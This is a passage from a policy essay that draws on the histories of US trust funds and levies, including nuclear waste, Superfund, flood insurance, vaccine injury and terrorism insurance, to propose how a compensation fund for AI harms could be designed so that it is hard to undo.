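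The Nuclear Waste Fund held $51.4 billion at the end of September 2025. It earned about $1.9 billion that year in interest and other income, while the waste program spent $22 million (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*). American reactors have produced roughly 97,000 tonnes of used fuel, most of which is still stored where it was produced (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*).

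Utilities sued over the missed deadline for removing the waste and won. Their damages come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that pays court awards against the United States without a new vote. This made it easier for the government to pay damages than to pay for removing the waste. Cawley (2009) reported that the government had paid $565 million and expected to owe more than $12 billion. By 2015 it had paid $5.3 billion, and the expected total had risen to $29 billion.

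Nevada's opposition probably contributed more to the failure than accounting did. The state fought the only site the law allowed, Yucca Mountain, which would have burdened one state for the benefit of many. It had a powerful ally in Harry Reid, who was Senate majority leader when the Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010. But the budget rules made delay easier for Washington to accept, because the fees reduced the deficit whether or not anything was being built. The fees stopped in 2014 only because a court found that the Energy Department could not justify charging for disposal without a plan for it.

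Accounting better explains what happened to the Crime Victims Fund. Congress created it in 1984 to support victims with fines paid by federal offenders, and has limited its yearly spending since 2000. The stated reason for the limit was to smooth out uneven deposits, which is sensible because one huge corporate fine can make deposits jump. But by September 2013 the fund held almost $9 billion, about twelve years of spending at that year's $730 million limit, which is far more than smoothing requires.

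The limit also made room in the budget for other programs. If a fund has $9 billion available and Congress lets it spend only $1 billion, Congress can count the other $8 billion as savings in an appropriations bill and use them to offset spending elsewhere. The $8 billion stays in the fund, so Congress can block it and count it again the next year. After years of pressure from victims' organizations, Congress more than tripled the limit in 2015, to $2.4 billion, and raised it to $4.4 billion in 2018. The limit then fell to about $1.4 billion by 2024 as deposits shrank.

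A large AI fund would be an obvious target for the same treatment, because it would hold a visible balance for people who do not yet know they will be victims. Developers who paid the levy might object, but they would have more reason to push for a lower levy than for generous compensation for victims.

### Levies that lapsed while the damage remained

Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, was designed to be hard to cut. Congress created it in December 1980, after the discovery of a leaking dump at Love Canal in New York, and taxed chemical and petroleum companies to pay for it. In his chapter *Superfund*, Patashnik explains that its designers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to shield it from competition with other programs and use as little general tax revenue as possible. They believed voters would be less committed to the cleanup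 if they saw its full cost.

The Superfund taxes expired in September 1985 and did not return until 1987. *How Superfund Sowed the Seeds of Its Own Instability* (Karch and Rose, 2019) quotes Patashnik as saying that work came to a "virtual standstill for more than a year". The taxes expired again at the end of 1995, and the new Republican Congress refused to renew them (Legal Planet, *Toxic Chemicals (3)*, 2010). The fund had largely used up its tax money by about 2003, and general revenue then paid most of the government's share of the cleanup.

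Industry opposition explains the lapse better than accounting does. A limited number of companies paid the taxes, including some that had not polluted any of the sites, and they only had to persuade Congress not to renew them. Polluters' legal duty to pay had no expiry date and survived. According to Legal Planet, the EPA had obtained more than $30 billion from private parties by 2010.

Congress restored the Superfund taxes partly because it needed revenue. In 2021 it brought back the chemical taxes to help offset an infrastructure bill, and they were expected to raise about $14.5 billion over ten years. In 2022 the Inflation Reduction Act restored the petroleum tax, which was expected to raise about $11.7 billion. The Act also removed a rule that had suspended the taxes whenever the fund's uncommitted balance passed $3.5 billion, according to the Earth and Water Group's *The Superfund Trust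 Fund is Growing*. The EPA can spend the new receipts without waiting for an appropriation. Congress responded by cutting the program's ordinary appropriation from about $1.3 billion in 2023 to about $540 million in 2024, so some of the tax revenue replaced existing funding.

The tax behind the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has been interrupted even more. Oil companies paid five cents a barrel from 1990 until the end of 1994, and then nothing until April 2006. The tax lapsed again for two months in 2018 and for all of 2019. Congress then restored it for a single year, and a later law extended it only to the end of 2025. At nine cents a barrel, its most recent rate, it adds about 0.15% to the price of $60 oil, so companies are unlikely to have fought very hard over it. The later gaps look more like neglect, because Congress had put the tax among dozens of temporary provisions that it renewed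 together, often late.

The long gap weakened the fund. From 2003, its balance was less than the $1 billion that the law then allowed it to spend on a single spill. It survived because it also received interest, penalties and repayments from polluters. The damage from the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 came to far more than the fund held, but BP could afford to pay for it. An AI fund could not count on that, since it would exist largely for cases in which the responsible developer runs out of money.

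### Risk corridors and the missing appropriation

The Affordable Care Act also promised to share health insurers' profits and losses from 2014 to 2016, when nobody knew how sick the new customers would be. An insurer whose costs were more than 3% above a target would receive part of the excess, and one whose costs were more than 3% below it would pay in. For example, an insurer with a target of $100 million and costs of $110 million was due $4.1 million.

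In February 2014 CBO expected the government to gain $8 billion from these "risk corridors", but for the first year insurers claimed $2.87 billion and owed only $362 million. The law named no source of money for the difference. Republican opponents called the payments a bailout, and in December 2014 Congress barred the health department from using its main accounts to make them. Insurers received 12.6% of what they were due, so the insurer in the example would have received about $517,000.

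Insurers got the rest, from the Judgment Fund, only after the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for them in *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* in April 2020. Large insurers could afford to wait, but many of the new nonprofit insurance cooperatives could not, and 12 of the 23 had failed by the end of 2015. The missing payments added to the cooperatives' other troubles, such as premiums set too low.

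Partisan opposition to the health law caused the refusal, and because the payments needed an appropriation, opponents could block them without repealing anything. The words "shall pay" eventually protected insurers that had lawyers and other income. People injured by an AI system would often be in a weaker position than the cooperatives, so a promise they could enforce only after five years in court would be worth much less to them.

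### Flood insurance and the price of accuracy

A fund can also get into trouble by charging premiums that cover its risk. In 2012 the National Flood Insurance Program owed the Treasury about $18 billion, mostly because of Hurricane Katrina, and about a fifth of its policies had explicitly subsidized premiums. That July Congress voted to phase out many of the subsidies. Premiums for second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded buildings would rise by 25% a year until they covered the risk, and many people who bought a home with subsidized premiums would have to pay the full rate at once.

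Hurricane Sandy struck three months later and pushed the program's debt to about $24 billion, which strengthened the financial case for the law. But political support for it collapsed as homeowners received their bills. In March 2014 Congress repealed some of the increases, ordered refunds and limited most yearly rises to 18%. Maxine Waters, one of the two representatives the 2012 law was named after, helped lead the reversal. In 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt.

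This happened partly because the homeowners knew exactly how much they were losing, while the saving was spread over all taxpayers. Accounting had little to do with it. The speed of the increases also mattered. In 2021 the agency that runs the program introduced a pricing method that ties each premium more closely to the building's risk. The new method kept the 18% limit, so many owners will take years to reach the full price, and it has lasted longer than the 2012 increases did.

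### Two programs that have survived

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid claims since 1988. Congress created it because lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market and lawmakers feared shortages. People with a covered injury must apply to the program before they can sue, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, so the tax on a dose of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25.

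The vaccine tax lapsed once, from January to August 1993, and Congress then made it permanent. It has lasted partly because it is small compared with the price of most vaccines, and because manufacturers get protection from lawsuits in return for collecting it. A steady flow of claims has also helped, since it means the compensation program has beneficiaries every year. The program has paid roughly $5 billion in all.

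The vaccine injury program's tax originally varied with each vaccine's record of injuries, from 6 cents for the combined diphtheria and tetanus vaccine to $4.56 for the one that also covered whooping cough. Congress adopted a flat rate in 1997, which is easier to administer but does not reward manufacturers for making safer vaccines. The program's fund has built up a balance of around $4 billion, while its $250,000 limit on compensation for pain and suffering has not changed since 1986. Inflation has reduced the value of that limit by about two-thirds, so some of the program's stability has come from compensating victims less in real terms.

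Terrorism insurance, by contrast, has lasted because taxpayers have had no claims to object to. Congress set it up in 2002 as a three-year program and has extended it four times. By the end of 2025, insurers had collected $73.2 billion in premiums for terrorism cover and the government had never paid a claim, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Flood insurance might be just as popular if it had never had to pay claims.

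The terrorism insurance program lapsed for 12 days from the end of 2014. Both parties supported the renewal, but Senator Tom Coburn blocked it in the last days of the session, largely over an attached plan for licensing insurance agents. Insurers had already filed exclusions that would take effect if the program expired. According to a press release from Senator Mike Crapo, a sponsor of the 2026 renewal, terrorism cover became "effectively unavailable" nationwide (*Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, 2026). BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners, says that some borrowers went into technical default on their loans. Crapo and BOMA both wanted the program renewed, so they had a reason to stress the damage, but independent testimony by Webel (2025), *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, confirms that exclusions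 took effect.

Congress renewed the program within two weeks of returning because the people hurt by a lapse were organized and noticed it immediately. About 60 groups endorsed the latest Senate bill, including bankers, hotels, art museums and the National Football League. The favorable scores described earlier made renewal easier, but they would not have produced this coalition.

The expiry dates have given Congress regular chances to renegotiate. Webel's comparison shows which terms it changed:

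| Term | Original program | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's deductible, as a share of its premiums | 7% | 20% |
| Insurer's share of losses above the deductible | 10% | 20% |
| Total yearly losses needed before the government pays | none | $200 million |
| Smallest attack that can qualify | $5 million | $5 million |
| Losses at which federal help stops | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Each change moved risk from taxpayers to insurers. A permanent program might have kept its generous early terms, because insurers would have had no reason to renegotiate them.

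An AI backstop might acquire defenders like these if lenders and large customers came to depend on insurance that it supported. The levy that funded it would have hardly any defenders and a few rich opponents, so the most likely failure is that the levy lapses while the government's promise remains. A law could suspend developers' protection from lawsuits whenever the levy lapsed, which would give them a reason to want it renewed. This is the kind of incentive Patashnik has in mind. Victims should keep their claims on the fund even if the levy lapses, or they would lose compensation because of a dispute between Congress and the industry.

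### What would make an AI fund harder to undo

Automatic spending authority would let the fund pay valid claims without a new vote. The nuclear utilities' damages and the delayed risk corridor payments show how much difference this makes. But the budget score would then include the whole expected cost, and Congress would lose the chance to decide after a disaster whether the rules still made sense. As a compromise, the oil spill fund lets the Coast Guard draw $50 million a year for emergencies without an appropriation, and originally let it borrow another $100 million for a single spill. That was too little for Deepwater Horizon, and Congress took eight weeks to allow repeated advances. An AI fund could pay the first few billion dollars automatically and require a vote for more, as long as the automatic part could support victims while Congress debated.

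Holding the money outside the Treasury would stop Congress from using the balance to offset other spending. Nuclear utilities have paid into both kinds of fund. The outside trusts for dismantling reactors have paid for work at closed plants, while the government's fund for nuclear waste has mostly accumulated interest. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of outside trusts, because a utility can dismantle a reactor without finding a state willing to take the waste. Reeves suggests a federal nuclear waste corporation as one way to move such decisions further from electoral politics.

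Using an outside trust would remove most of an AI bill's appeal on paper. If the Treasury collected a levy and passed it to independent trustees, the transfer would normally count as spending immediately, so the bill would not show an early saving as CLASS did. The trustees would also answer less directly to voters. They would have to avoid technology shares, which could crash in the same disaster the fund was meant to pay for. Safe bonds would solve that problem but earn less, and the money would still sit idle until a disaster came.

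Capping a fund's balance would limit idle money, but it can leave the fund short later. Most American banks paid no deposit insurance premiums between 1996 and 2006 because the fund had reached its target, and the fund ran out of money during the financial crisis that followed. A lower, permanent levy would be safer than a high one that stops when the fund reaches its target.

Contributions also need to keep up with losses. With inflation of 3%, a levy fixed at $200 million a year would be worth only $149 million in today's money after ten years. When Congress restored the Superfund petroleum tax in 2022, it indexed the tax to inflation. But inflation is a poor guide to AI risk because the use of AI can grow many times faster than prices. The terrorism program offers a better model. The amount that insurers must bear before taxpayers take a permanent loss is now tied to the size of the insurers'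 business, and it rose from $37.5 billion to about $53.3 billion by 2025 without a new law. The program's overall limit is fixed at $100 billion and would be nearly $180 billion if it had kept up with inflation. An AI levy tied to developers' revenue would grow with the industry, though it might collect too much if AI became safer as it spread. Developers' payments would also rise each year without a vote by legislators.

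An AI levy with no expiry date would not lapse through neglect or because opponents stalled its renewal. Congress could easily forget a small levy when many renewals fall due together. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that government funding and several major programs were all due to expire on 11 December 2026. But a permanent levy could also keep a bad formula in place for decades, and terrorism insurance improved because expiry dates forced Congress to revisit it. The law could make the levy permanent and let the government's promise to cover new losses expire about every seven years. Congress would then have to review that promise, which insurers and developers most want to keep, while the levy kept raising money.

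Regular re-estimates would correct the levy as evidence about AI harms improved, but only if someone acted on them. The Department of Energy was supposed to review the nuclear waste fee periodically and adjust it if necessary, but it left the fee unchanged for three decades, until a court intervened. Reeves describes a stronger procedure that Congress used for closing military bases. An independent commission drew up a list of bases to close, which took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days, so members could not save their own bases individually. An independent panel could set the AI levy in the same way.

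That would shift a taxing decision to an unelected panel, and a hostile Congress could still withhold the panel's funding. The Affordable Care Act created a board with similar powers to restrain Medicare spending. Opponents called it a "death panel", it never had any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018.

Revised risk estimates could also cause the kind of sudden increase in charges that undid the flood insurance law. If experts raised the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 1% to 2%, an accurate levy would double from $200 million to $400 million. If increases were limited to 18% a year, as for flood insurance, the levy would take five years to reach $400 million and would collect about $370 million less than expected claims in the meantime. Taxpayers could cover that gap, or the fund could start with a higher levy than its best estimate requires. Either option would probably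 be cheaper than an accurate levy that Congress repealed after two years.
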